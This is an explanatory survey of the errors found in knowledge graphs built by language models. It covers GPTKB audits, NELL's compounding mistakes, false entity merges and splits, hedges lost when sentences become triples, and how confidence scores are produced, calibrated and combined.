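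A model can also raise its accuracy by producing fewer facts. In the trial for version 2.0, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of three models, had the highest share of true triples, at 86.5%. It produced a median of 8 facts per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 anyway because they wanted broad coverage.

### What the audit of version 1.5 found

Wrong objects are a more common error than made-up entities, though less striking. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, sampled triples from version 1.5 until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these (64%), the object was wrong, and it was usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th district in the nineteenth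 century.

Another nine triples had non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure subjects, so at most 18% of the errors involved an invented subject. The last nine had dubious relations, probably because the program had merged relations with different meanings. For example, in one triple the television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, its identifier in the film database IMDb.

Accuracy varied somewhat by subject area. It was highest for locations (75.7% true) and people (74.2%), and lowest for business (68.9%) and sports (67.5%), where many facts are numbers or soon go out of date. Politics had the highest share of false triples, which Ghosh and colleagues link to polarised political debate. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the politics figures (72.7% true, 0% plausible and 27.3% false) would fit a sample of only eleven triples.

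All of these figures are well below the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scored on MMLU, a standard test of general and academic knowledge. The scores aren't directly comparable, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions chosen by people, while the loop's questions depend on the model's earlier answers. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can fill a graph accurately.

Spouse triples often lack their reverse. If Ann is Bob's spouse, Bob is Ann's, so each triple should have a second one pointing the other way. In the first build, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples did. In version 1.5 the share was 16%, and it was only 23% for siblings, the most complete of the common symmetric relations. Some reverse triples are missing because the program never prompted the model about the second person or got an empty answer. To test this, the audit prompted GPT-4.1 directly for the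 missing half of 100 spouse statements. The model gave the right name 9% of the time and nothing 13% of the time, and it hallucinated in the other cases.

A missing triple isn't false, but it makes the answer depend on where a query starts. If the graph lists Bob as Ann's spouse but doesn't list Ann as Bob's, a search from Bob may miss the marriage that a search from Ann finds. Since marriage always holds in both directions, a program could add the reverse triples automatically, but it would also copy every wrong spouse to a second entity.

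The auditors also found patterns that can't be detected by checking triples one at a time. Version 1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of the people in it. Among politicians with a stated gender, women outnumber men by about three to one, which is far from reality even if every one of those triples is true. The whole graph has 196,000 triples with the value "female" and 168,000 with "male". In version 2.0, Hu and colleagues count 34,000 women and 70,000 men, so the balance reversed from one build to the next. The auditors attribute the surplus of women to deliberate debiasing by OpenAI, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

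### Whether accuracy falls with depth

If wrong triples made later answers worse, accuracy should fall from layer to layer, and in the first build it did. The share of verifiable entities dropped steadily and levelled off at about 70% in the tenth layer. The web check confirmed 38% of triples in the first five layers and 31% across all ten, so the rate in the last five must have been below 31%. Hu and colleagues conclude that quality declines with depth but does not collapse within ten layers.

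The audit of version 1.5 tested 100 triples from each layer and found no significant decline, although fewer and fewer of the entities were in Wikidata. Samples of that size have a margin of error of eight or nine points either way, so the audit could have missed a slow decline.

The loop's design helps explain why errors don't compound. Every request goes to the same unchanged model, and in the first two builds only the entity's name carried over from earlier triples. A false triple about Bush can put a useless name in the queue, but it can't change the model's output about MIT. Deeper layers are probably less accurate simply because their subjects are more obscure. Version 2.0 carries over a little more, because each request includes a description that GPT-5.1 wrote using the triple that introduced the entity. If that triple was wrong, the next request may include a wrong description.

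### NELL, a system that learned from its own facts

Errors built on each other in NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which predates large language models. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes how NELL started with 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched web text for patterns around the known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and used the patterns to find new examples. It stored the best-supported candidates as beliefs and retrained itself on the enlarged collection. After 67 days it had 242,453 beliefs.

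Judges checked 100 new beliefs from each third of the run. Precision fell from 90% in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last, and was 74% overall.

NELL mistakenly stored "persistent cookies" as a baked good. It had already stored cookies as a baked good, so when it found the phrase "cookies are enabled in" on web pages about browser settings, it learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods. That pattern led it to "persistent cookies". A second component, which scored phrases by their spelling, gave a high score to anything ending in "cookies". NELL treated the agreement between the two components as strong support, but both had learned from the same stored beliefs, so their agreement was not independent evidence. This version of NELL also never removed a stored belief.

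Feedback explains only part of the decline. Carlson and colleagues point out that NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds would have been less accurate anyway. Their figures for individual categories suggest that the damage was concentrated in some of them. Precision for record labels was 100% in all three periods. For card games, where NELL ran into casino spam, precision fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, while the number of new entries rose from 584 to 2,472. The precision estimates use only 25 beliefs per category and period, but the card games category grew fastest when all its sampled entries were wrong, as one would expect from a system that trains on its own mistakes.

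NELL's design allowed for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. In this run, people did little more than approve or reject the inference rules it proposed, which took a few minutes after every tenth round.

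## Mistaken identity: when two entities are merged or one is split

A mistake about identity can spoil every triple on a node, even if each was correct when a model wrote it, whereas a wrong relation or object spoils only one triple. A false merge puts two people, companies or places on one node, while a false split spreads a single entity over several nodes. Both happen during entity resolution, when a program assigns each new name to a node.

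### How a program picks the node

GPTKB 2.0, the graph that GPT-5.1 filled from memory, matches names to entities as it grows. Suppose the model produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program converts "Munich" into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar name embeddings. As in GPTKB Studio, a language model then picks one of these candidates, marks the name as new or abstains. If the only Munich among them is the German city, the right answer is "new", because an actor's notable work can't be a city. The program then creates a second Munich node, and later decisions rely on the model's description of it as a 2005 film.

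If the right entity isn't among the five candidates, the model can't choose it, and the graph gets a duplicate. Common names make this likely. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", each at a different university. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second comparison for names the model had marked as new. It covers only entities with exactly the same name and ranks them by how similar their descriptions are. In a smaller build without this step, 22 of the 100 entities they checked had duplicates, compared with 5 of 100 in the full graph, although they drew the two samples differently.

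Parallel processing can also create duplicates. If a program handles "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time and neither is in the graph yet, it can't match one to the other, so it creates a node for each. GPTKB 2.0 avoids this by holding back similar names until the first one has a node.

Many systems match entities without a language model. According to *Less is More*, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG use simple string matching, which fails to link names that differ because of abbreviations, translations or typing errors.

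### What a false merge does to the surrounding facts

Suppose a graph has separate nodes for two women named Maria Garcia, a cardiologist and an architect. Each node has 20 facts, and every fact links to a different entity. If a program merges the two nodes, the combined node has 40 facts, and a query about either woman also returns 20 facts about the other.

The merge also creates false paths through the node. A two-step path runs from one neighbour of a node, through the node, to another neighbour. Before the merge, each woman's node joined its 20 neighbours in 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, or 380 in total. The merged node joins 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The additional 400 paths (20 × 20) all lead from a neighbour of one woman to a neighbour of the other, for example from the cardiologist's hospital to a museum that the architect designed. More than half of the paths through the merged node are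 therefore false. By comparison, one false fact on a node with 20 true ones adds at most 20 false paths.

The real number is usually below 400, because some facts are dates or numbers that don't link to other entities, and the two people may share neighbours. A merge like this is hard to detect by checking triples one at a time, because each of the 40 sources mentions a Maria Garcia and so every triple seems to match its source.

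Restat, Bruns and colleagues (2026) give an example in *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data*. Adele and Lionel Richie each released a single called "Hello". If a graph merges the two singles into one node, Richie is two steps from the record label XL, which never signed him. The merged node also loses Adele's release year and Richie's track count, and its extra links make it look more important than either single.

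In the GPTKB 2.0 triple (Guidobaldo II della Rovere, influenced by, Eleonora Gonzaga), Eleonora is the duke's mother, who died in 1550. The program wrongly merged her with a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622, so the graph now lists an empress as an influence on a man who lived a century before her. The damage is probably smaller than in the Garcia example, because GPT-5.1 listed facts for a node whose description clearly refers to the empress. But the mother may never get a node, in which case all the facts about her are missing.

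There is little evidence on how often such confusion reaches an answer. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) put 20 questions about US company filings to three systems, three times each. Six of the 180 answers confidently named a wrong company or cited a wrong filing. All six came from a system that wrote database queries, and in each case it had treated people with the same surname as one person. The graph system, which first looked up each person's official identifier, made no such errors. Amin deliberately chose mostly people with shared surnames and built the graph from structured filings rather than with a model. The result supports using identifiers where they exist, but it doesn't give an error rate for model-built graphs.

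### What a false split breaks and hides

A false split removes true paths. If a program divides a person's 20 facts evenly between two nodes, 100 (10 × 10) of the 190 paths connecting pairs of those facts disappear. A question that needs one fact from each node may then have no answer, although the graph contains both facts.

Splitting an entity can also hide contradictions. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) gives the example of two chunks of text that yield different birth years for Newton, 1643 and 1645. A rule that people have only one birth year will flag the conflict if both triples are on one node, but not if one is on "Isaac Newton" and the other on "Newton", because each node then has a single birth year.

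Duplicates can make up a large share of a graph. Meher and Domeniconi (2025), in *Inside CORE-KG*, studied 20 American court cases about human smuggling, in which one man may appear as "Defendant Lewis", "driver Lewis" and "smuggler". In the graphs they built with Microsoft's GraphRAG, an average of 30.5% of nodes were duplicates. Their system lowered this rate by a third by replacing such variants with one name before extraction and using a more specific prompt. In the first court case, duplicates fell from 32 of 94 nodes to 13 of 51.

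In GPTKB 2.0, counting every distinct name as a separate entity would give the Eurozone 365 members. Entity resolution reduces the count to 30, which is still 43% above the true number of 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the surplus to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

Using names as identifiers would also cause false merges. In GPTKB 2.0, 41,275 names each belong to more than one entity, and 131,990 entities have one of these names.

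### Error rates in GPTKB 2.0

Hu and colleagues checked 400 identity decisions by hand, 100 of each type.

| Decision | Correct | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merge under the same name | 98% | The two Eleonora Gonzagas |
| Merge under an alias | 91% | GSettings, a programming interface, merged with dconf, the storage system behind it |
| Split despite the same name | 100% | None found |
| Split under different names | 95% | A square in Mexico City with one node as "Plaza Etiopía" and another as "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia" |

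Alias merges are the weakest point, probably because related things often have related names. The sample of 100 same-name pairs contained no false splits, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The figure for splits under different names may be too favourable, because the checkers looked only at the 20 most similar names for each entity and would have missed a duplicate under a very different name.

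While exploring its first 500,000 entities, the program linked about 5.8 million triples to existing nodes. If even 2% of those links were wrong, about 116,000 triples would point to the wrong entity.

### Why large nodes attract more errors

The chance of a false merge can also depend on how many records a node already has. Han, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) using French government suppliers, whose official company numbers show which records belong together. They gave a model between one and 16 records of a company, then a new record from a different company with a similar name, and asked whether it belonged with the others. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly matched 0.5% of these new records when given one existing record and 24.5% when given 16. In six open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, the rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

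The additional records also helped models recognise true matches. Sonnet 5 accepted 71% of them instead of 11%. The open models, though, became only slightly better at telling companies apart, and most of the change came from accepting proposed matches more readily. The variety of the records seems to matter, because 16 different records contain more cities and parts of names that a different company might share. Prompt length doesn't explain the change, since repeating a single record 16 times lowered the false match rate in five of the six models.

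One false merge can then lead to another. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from the wrong company, then offered the model a second record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted the second record in 55.1% of cases, compared with 30.8% when all four records were correct. The rate also rose for the other open models. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 11.3% to 17.0%, which could be chance, but with reasoning switched on it rose more, from 13.2% to 24.5%.

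The effect of size disappeared for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a full address usually identifies the company. Names in running text rarely come with anything so specific, so graphs built from text are probably closer to the French case. GPTKB 2.0 may be less exposed because its model receives one description per candidate, however many facts the node has. Han and colleagues didn't test that design.

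The study tested two remedies. With a stricter threshold for joining records, set using labelled examples, five of the six open models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as they did when comparing with a single record, with no detectable loss of precision. Rechecking records after joining them added nothing.

### How one wrong identity link joins whole groups

Programs that compare records in pairs use transitive closure to put every record connected by a chain of matches into one group. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C are also treated as the same entity. *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo, Braschler and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is risky when records come from many sources. If a program correctly groups five records of one entity and six of another, then wrongly matches one record from each group, closure produces 30 false pairs (5 × 6).

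TransClean uses the same rule to find errors. It has the matching model compare A and C directly, even though closure has already grouped them. If the model rejects many such pairs in a group, one of the links is probably false, and TransClean looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group. Across several datasets with many sources, this raised F1 by an average of 24 points over ordinary pairwise matching. The matchers were small models trained for the task, not large language models. The method would miss errors in a group where the model wrongly accepts every implied pair.

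Web data from before today's language models shows that closure can group very different entities as if they were the same. Publishers of linked data use owl:sameAs to declare that two identifiers refer to the same thing. *sameAs.cc* (Beek, Raad and colleagues, 2018) collected more than 558 million of these links and computed their closure. The largest group had 177,794 identifiers, including ones for Albert Einstein and for various countries. A wrong link has the same effect on closure whether a person or a language model created it.

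### Whether merging duplicates improves answers

*Less is More* argues that without entity resolution, GraphRAG reduces to ordinary retrieval of text chunks. Every triple comes from one chunk. If a program never joins entities from different chunks, the graph consists of separate pieces, one for each chunk. Retrieving a piece returns only facts that its chunk already contains, so retrieving the chunk would work as well.

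The paper calls this an intuitive argument rather than a formal proof. It also describes an extreme case, in which two nodes both spelled "Einstein" stay separate because they come from different chunks, whereas actual systems at least merge identical names. The proposition therefore shows that GraphRAG needs some entity resolution, but not how much a better method would help.

To measure that, the researchers cleaned the graphs that four GraphRAG systems built from four document collections, covering agriculture, computer science, law and a mixture of subjects. Their program merged entities with similar embeddings until the number of entities had fallen by 40%. A language model also gave each triple a reliability score from 0 to 1, and the program deleted those that scored too low. A model then compared the answers from the original and cleaned graphs for 125 questions per collection, seeing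 each pair of answers in both orders.

The cleaned graphs won between 50.0% and 58.4% of the overall comparisons. With 250 judgements per result, the margin of error is at least six points, so most of the 16 results, taken individually, could be due to chance. But 15 favoured the cleaned graph and the other was a tie, which suggests a small real gain. Its size is uncertain, partly because the paper gives two figures for LightRAG on the legal documents, 51.6% and 57.6%.

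Skipping merging hurt results more than skipping filtering, and merging entities at random was worse than skipping either. Keeping duplicates as separate nodes linked by a "synonym" relation is easier to undo than merging, but it often produced worse answers, perhaps because retrieval then needs more steps.

The judge had no answer key and rated how comprehensive, varied and helpful the answers were, so the gain isn't evidence that they became more accurate. The 40% was a target chosen in advance, not a count of duplicates, and some of the merges were false. In the computer science graph, "Support Vector Machine Model" and "Naive Bayes Model" were both merged into "Decision Tree", although these are three different methods. On the legal and mixed collections, answers from the cleaned graphs still rated competitively even after the program had removed 70% of the entities. The researchers conclude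 that GraphRAG tolerates some over-merging as long as the broad meaning survives. Alternatively, a judge without an answer key may not detect when a fact belongs to a different method.

The filter may also have confused identities. Its prompt included the triple but not the source passage. The model gave a score of 0.1 to a triple about Michael Scott's involvement in a lawsuit by the US financial regulator, on the grounds that he is a character in the television series *The Office*. It gave the same score to a triple listing Turtle as a borrower in a financial agreement, on the grounds that turtles don't borrow money. The paper presents both as successful removals, but in documents like these Michael Scott could be a real defendant and Turtle a company.

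## Lost hedges and the confidence attached to a fact

A triple can have the right entities and relation and still be stronger than the statement it came from. Authors hedge a claim with "may", date it, limit it to certain patients or attribute it to someone, and a bare triple has no place for these qualifications. Some systems attach a confidence score to each triple, but the score usually estimates how likely it is that the triple was extracted correctly, which can be very different from how sure the author was of the claim.

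### One medical sentence as a triple

This invented sentence is about ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs: "In a 2019 trial, Lee's team reported that ACE inhibitors may slow kidney disease in adults with diabetes, but pregnant women should not take them." A model with a short list of medical relations would probably return (ACE inhibitors, treat, kidney disease).

| Words in the sentence | What the triple no longer shows |
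|---|---|
| "In a 2019 trial" | The date and the kind of evidence |
| "Lee's team reported" | Who made the claim |
| "may" | The authors' uncertainty |
| "slow" | That the effect is only partial |
| "in adults with diabetes" | Which patients the result covers |
| "pregnant women should not take them" | The warning |

The missing warning is the most dangerous loss, because these drugs can harm a fetus. A program that looks up treatments for a pregnant patient with kidney disease would find the triple but no warning against using the drugs.

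The model could store the warning as a second triple, but only if the schema has a relation for it. *MedKGent*, the graph of medical abstracts, has 12 relations, including "treat", "cause" and "prevent", but none that expresses a denial or a possibility. The closest to a hedge is "associate", which is also the most common relation in the graph. The program also keeps only one relation between any two entities. If one abstract reports that a drug treats a disease and another that it causes the disease at high doses, a language model picks one relation and the other is lost, although both reports may be correct.

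Some prompts encourage models to remove hedges. *SocraticKG* (2026) describes a system that prompts the model to reduce each relation to a concise verb phrase, so that relations with the same meaning are easier to merge later. A model following this instruction will tend to shorten "may slow" to "slows".

Splitting a phrase into smaller facts can also change its meaning. "Old man" can be split safely, because an old man is a man and is old. But a former senator is not a senator and a fake gun is not a gun, so splitting those phrases the same way would produce false facts. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) makes explicit exceptions for such phrases in its extraction rules.

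### How often the losses happen

Rates for these losses are hard to find. *KGCQual* (2026) lists undetected negation among the extraction errors that pass into finished graphs. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) uses the term "conditional generalization" for errors that turn a fact true only for some patients, disease stages or treatments into a general one. Experts found that 859 of 1,888 triples from medical guidelines (45%) were incorrect and sorted them into five categories: conditional generalization, unsupported facts, wrong entities, imprecise relations and reversed directions. The share of triples rejected for a lost condition is therefore at most 45%.

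The answer keys in the usual benchmarks contain only bare triples, so an extractor that drops "may" or "in 2019" still scores a point. The precision figures from benchmarks such as Re-DocRED therefore leave out most of the losses in the table above, and the true share of faithful triples is probably lower than these figures.

Meaning can also change when a model turns a graph's triples back into sentences. *OMNIA* (2026) tested this on 500 candidate triples, some of them false. With a simple prompt, the model changed the meaning of 38 (8%). With a prompt that told it to leave false statements alone and avoid negative constructions, it changed none. The wording of the second prompt suggests that the model had been correcting false triples by adding "not". After such a correction, the sentence a user sees may be true but contradict what the database contains.

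### Formats that keep the qualifiers

Richer formats can record the lost words. The simplest adds negative relations, as in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, where a denied fact gets a relation whose name starts with "Not". A contradiction between two statements is then visible in the graph. Such a relation would have preserved the negation in the sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize.

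Another option is to attach qualifiers to the triple. *TriQua* (2026) allows several per triple, for time, place, cause, sequence, provenance and constraints. It follows a Wikidata rule that a qualifier can modify the main triple but never another qualifier. This avoids ambiguity but makes some statements awkward, such as a certain fact with an uncertain date. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) adds a list of conditions to each fact, such as "during pregnancy". One worked example in its prompts has ACE inhibitors as a negated entity and "in pregnancy" as a required condition, which is close to what it would take to represent the sentence about Lee's trial.

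*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) represents qualifiers as nodes, much like the workaround for Marie Curie's two prizes. Each experiment or set of model runs has its own node, and a statement becomes a path through these nodes. If the schema has no way to express a qualifier, the program deletes the whole statement instead of storing it without the condition. According to the paper, this also removes triples that match the text. That seems the right choice for medical or scientific graphs, since a user can look elsewhere for a missing fact but would have no reason to doubt one stored without its condition.

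All of these designs can express more than a bare triple, but how much they recover in practice depends on whether the model fills in the fields and whether retrieval passes them on. The number of qualified edges in a graph (the climate graph has 35,523 of one type) doesn't show either.

### Where confidence scores come from

A confidence score can't restore a lost hedge. A model may give a triple 0.98 because it is almost certain that the sentence links ACE inhibitors to kidney disease, even though the sentence contains the word "may". A user who reads 0.98 as the chance that the drugs work has misunderstood the score.

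In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Model for Uncertainty Aware Graph Processing*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2024) sort methods for scoring a model's answers into four groups. Developers use all four to score triples.

The cheapest way is to ask the model for a number along with each triple.

The second way uses token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A program can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a triple to score the triple. If the subject, relation and object have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the score is about 0.60. Long names tend to score lower because they have more tokens, and a low score may only mean that the model could have used a different wording. The developer has to calculate the score during extraction. In the framework of TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues,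 this kind of score is undefined for someone who has only the finished graph.

The third way is to repeat the extraction and count how often each triple appears. *MedKGent* runs the same prompt 50 times with some randomness, and a triple that appears in 45 of the 50 outputs gets a confidence score of 0.9. As with the repeated runs on Babylon, this doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If all 50 outputs drop the word "may", the triple gets a score of 1.0.

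The fourth way is to train a classifier on triples that people have already labelled as right or wrong. Lin and colleagues' classifier uses 86 features of each triple, including the language model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and facts about the entities. They compared it with other scores on Re-DocRED, but not with repeated extraction. They measured each score by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong triple as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

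| Source of the score | Triples from Qwen3.5-27B | Triples from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| Stated confidence | 0.754 | 0.792 |
| A second model that checks the triple against the document | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Trained classifier | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Trained classifier plus the second model | 0.892 | 0.926 |

Asking the model directly worked clearly better than using token probabilities. Among the methods that don't use a second model, the classifier did best, but it learned from labelled documents from the same benchmark. Part of its lead may come from learning the annotators' habits. A developer with a new collection of documents would also have to pay for labels first.

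*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) uses a fixed formula instead:

score = base confidence × evidence type × evidence strength + adjustment

The evidence-type factor is 1 if the text states the fact explicitly, 0.85 if the fact is implicit and 0.7 if the model inferred it. The adjustment is +0.15 if earlier triples support the new one and −0.3 if they contradict it. With a base confidence of 0.9, implicit evidence and a strength of 0.8, the product is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61. Support from earlier triples raises the score to 0.76, and a contradiction lowers it to 0.31. The formula has the advantage that anyone can retrace the calculation. But the weights are round numbers that someone chose, and a score of 0.76 does not necessarily mean a 76% chance of being right. Without a cap, the formula can also produce scores above 1.

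### Calibration error and the Brier score

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, but it would change the conclusions of a user who read the scores as probabilities. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of triples that are true. Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) explain in *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* that, for a calibrated model, 99 out of 100 predictions with a score of 0.99 should be correct.

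The usual measure is expected calibration error. A program sorts the triples into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of true triples in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

calibration error = Σ (triples in group / all triples) × |share true − average score|

Suppose 1,000 triples have a confidence score of 0.9 and 750 of them are true. The calibration error is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. If the graph has another 1,000 triples with a score of 0.5, and 500 of them are true, that group's error is zero and the average error across both groups falls to 0.075. The scores in the first group are still 0.15 too high, so a low average can hide a range of scores that is badly calibrated, often the high range that users rely on most.

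The Brier score works on single triples. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a true triple counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For the 1,000 triples with a score of 0.9:

Brier score = (750 × (1 − 0.9)² + 250 × (0 − 0.9)²) / 1,000 = (7.5 + 202.5) / 1,000 = 0.21

A lower Brier score is better. If the program gave all 1,000 triples a score of 0.75 instead, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.1875. Those scores would match the share of triples that are true, but they would be useless for telling the true triples from the false ones. A program that gave every true triple a 1 and every false one a 0 would have a Brier score of zero. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate true triples from false ones, while calibration error measures only calibration.

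Developers can often repair poor calibration afterwards. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses triples with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Safavi and colleagues tested this and similar methods on older models that predict missing triples. In the most extreme case, fitting a stepped curve instead cut the calibration error from 0.795 to 0.016.

The researchers got that result by assuming that any triple missing from the graph was false. When they treated missing triples as unknown until someone had checked them, the same methods worked much less well. The same problem should affect scores for extracted triples. If an answer key has gaps, as the Re-DocRED key does, a program calibrated against it will learn to score some true facts too low.

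### Google's Knowledge Vault

Google researchers built a graph with calibrated scores long before language models were used for this work. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes 1.6 billion candidate triples from the web, each with an estimated probability of being true. Four kinds of program extracted them from running text, page layouts, tables and the labels that site owners add to their pages. To score a triple, a classifier used the square root of the number of sources in which each kind of program found it and the average score that program gave it. The square root limits the influence of facts that thousands of pages repeat. Each relation had its own classifier, because a program can be reliable for birthplaces and poor for employers. Platt scaling then converted the classifiers' outputs into probabilities.

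The system also used a prior, an estimate of how likely a triple is before considering the web evidence. It learned this from Freebase, which people had largely checked by hand. For example, two indirect sentences suggested that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the extraction programs together gave the triple a score of only 0.14. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, which raised the score to 0.61. Across the graph, the prior increased the number of triples with a score above 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million. But because such a prior favours the typical case, it would equally raise the score of a false triple claiming that someone who grew up in Madison and studied elsewhere had attended the university.

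About 90% of the triples with a score of 0.9 were true, meaning that they were in Freebase. A triple counted as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and relation, and the test excluded the rest. When people labelled a sample by hand, the AUROC of the full system fell from 0.959 to 0.869. The prior alone fell the most, from 0.943 to 0.843, probably because it was trained on Freebase, which had also supplied the original labels.

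Only 7.1 million of the 330 million triples that Knowledge Vault extracted from running text had confidence scores above 0.9. The 2023 retrospective *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* attributes 94 million of the 100 million confident extractions to websites with a regular page layout, and concludes that web extraction yielded less than researchers had hoped. Language models now do most of their extraction from running text, the source Knowledge Vault handled worst.

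A probability also doesn't show when a fact was true. Dong and colleagues give the example of Eric Schmidt and Larry Page, who were both chief executives of Google at different times. Both triples deserve a high score, so a user who wants the current chief executive needs dates to choose between them. The team left this problem for later work.

### What a cut-off hides

Many systems use scores only to decide which triples to keep. *MedKGent* drops a triple that appears in fewer than 30 of its 50 outputs, and the filter in *Less is More* also uses a cut-off.

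Suppose a program keeps triples that score at least 0.8 and then discards the scores. If the scores were calibrated, about 19 in 100 of the triples that scored 0.81 are false, compared with 1 in 100 of those that scored 0.99. An equal mix of the two is 10% false, and without the scores readers can't tell which triples are more likely to be wrong. They also can't distinguish a rejected triple that scored 0.79 from one that scored 0.05, because both are missing from the graph.

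A program can avoid most of this damage by storing the scores, as *MedKGent* does for the triples it keeps. A hospital could then use only triples above 0.99, while a researcher looking for ideas might accept 0.6. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) suggest that applications can rely on triples with very high probabilities, that extraction programs can learn from those with very low probabilities as examples of mistakes, and that human labels would be most useful for those in between.

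The same cut-off can also give very different accuracy for different programs. This second Google study covered 12 extraction programs, ten of which gave scores. Among triples with a score of at least 0.7, accuracy ranged from 24% for one program to 93% for another. For the weakest program, high-scoring triples were no more accurate than the rest. A threshold on raw scores from several models is therefore close to arbitrary unless someone has calibrated each model first.

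### Combining several reports of one triple

When several sources yield the same triple, the score should usually rise. A common formula multiplies the chances that each report is unfounded. Two independent sources with a score of 0.7 give

1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

If the second source is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence and the score should stay at 0.7. The formula doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources, so the program has to identify the independent ones before applying it.

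Even if the sources are independent, 0.91 is only one defensible answer. If the triple was as likely to be true as false before either report, Bayes' rule combines two reports at 0.7 into 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

*MedKGent* applies the first formula whenever a new abstract yields a triple that is already in the graph, so repetition can only raise a triple's score. In the paper's own example, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 0.97. The system accepts scores as low as 0.6, and five reports at that level are enough to reach 0.99. It merged 8.9 million extracted triples into just under 3 million, and a large share of them ended up at about 0.95. These scores are weak support for the paper's view that the graph is robust, because the formula would give a high score to any claim that many abstracts repeat, even when several of them describe a single trial. The same language model also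 read all the abstracts, so it could misread a standard phrase the same way each time.

Google's data contains that kind of failure. In the 2015 study, triples were generally more likely to be true if more programs or web pages yielded them, but there were sharp exceptions. Accuracy dropped when the number of programs rose from eight to nine, mainly because some of the programs worked in similar ways. It also dropped for triples found in 1,000 to 1,100 sources, mainly because one program had made the same mistake on many pages. The researchers traced the errors in 25 false triples and found that one came from the web page itself and the other 24 came from extraction. For graphs like this, confirming a triple with a second extraction method is often more useful than finding it on a second web page.

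Simple voting did badly. It scores a triple by the share of reports about its subject and relation that support it. If there is only one report, its triple scores 1, but only 56% of the triples with that score were true. A better method estimated each source's accuracy from its triples, used that to recalculate the triples' probabilities, and repeated both steps. After further refinements, 94% of the triples with scores above 0.9 were true. About 20% of those below 0.1 were also true, so deleting every low-scoring triple would have removed many correct facts.

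Knowledge Vault had a cruder protection against copies. It counted each web domain once, so two pages on the same blog claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya counted as one report. Two blogs that copied from each other still counted as two. Dong and colleagues planned to add a method for detecting copies.

### Whether scores improve answers

*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of passing confidence scores to the model that writes the answer. For each question, a small model proposes a path through the graph and gives a confidence score. A larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo in the main tests, receives the facts on the path and the score, then gives an answer and its own confidence in it.

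The small model learned its scores from questions with known answers. For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", the path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, and only Spike is right. The training score is the share of right candidates, pulled towards one half so that paths with few candidates don't get extreme values:

(0.5 + right candidates) / (1 + all candidates) = (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.5

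If the path also requires a male sibling, only Spike remains and the score rises to (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75.

Lu and colleagues then removed the scores and left the rest of the system unchanged. They did this for two versions of the small model, one trained only on examples and one also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

| Small model | F1 with scores | F1 without | Calibration error with scores | Calibration error without |
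|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.045 | 0.206 |

The answers hardly improved, but the confidence attached to them became much more accurate, which helps users decide when to double-check. The effect has limits, though, since the calibration error on a second set of more complex questions was still about 0.18 with the scores.

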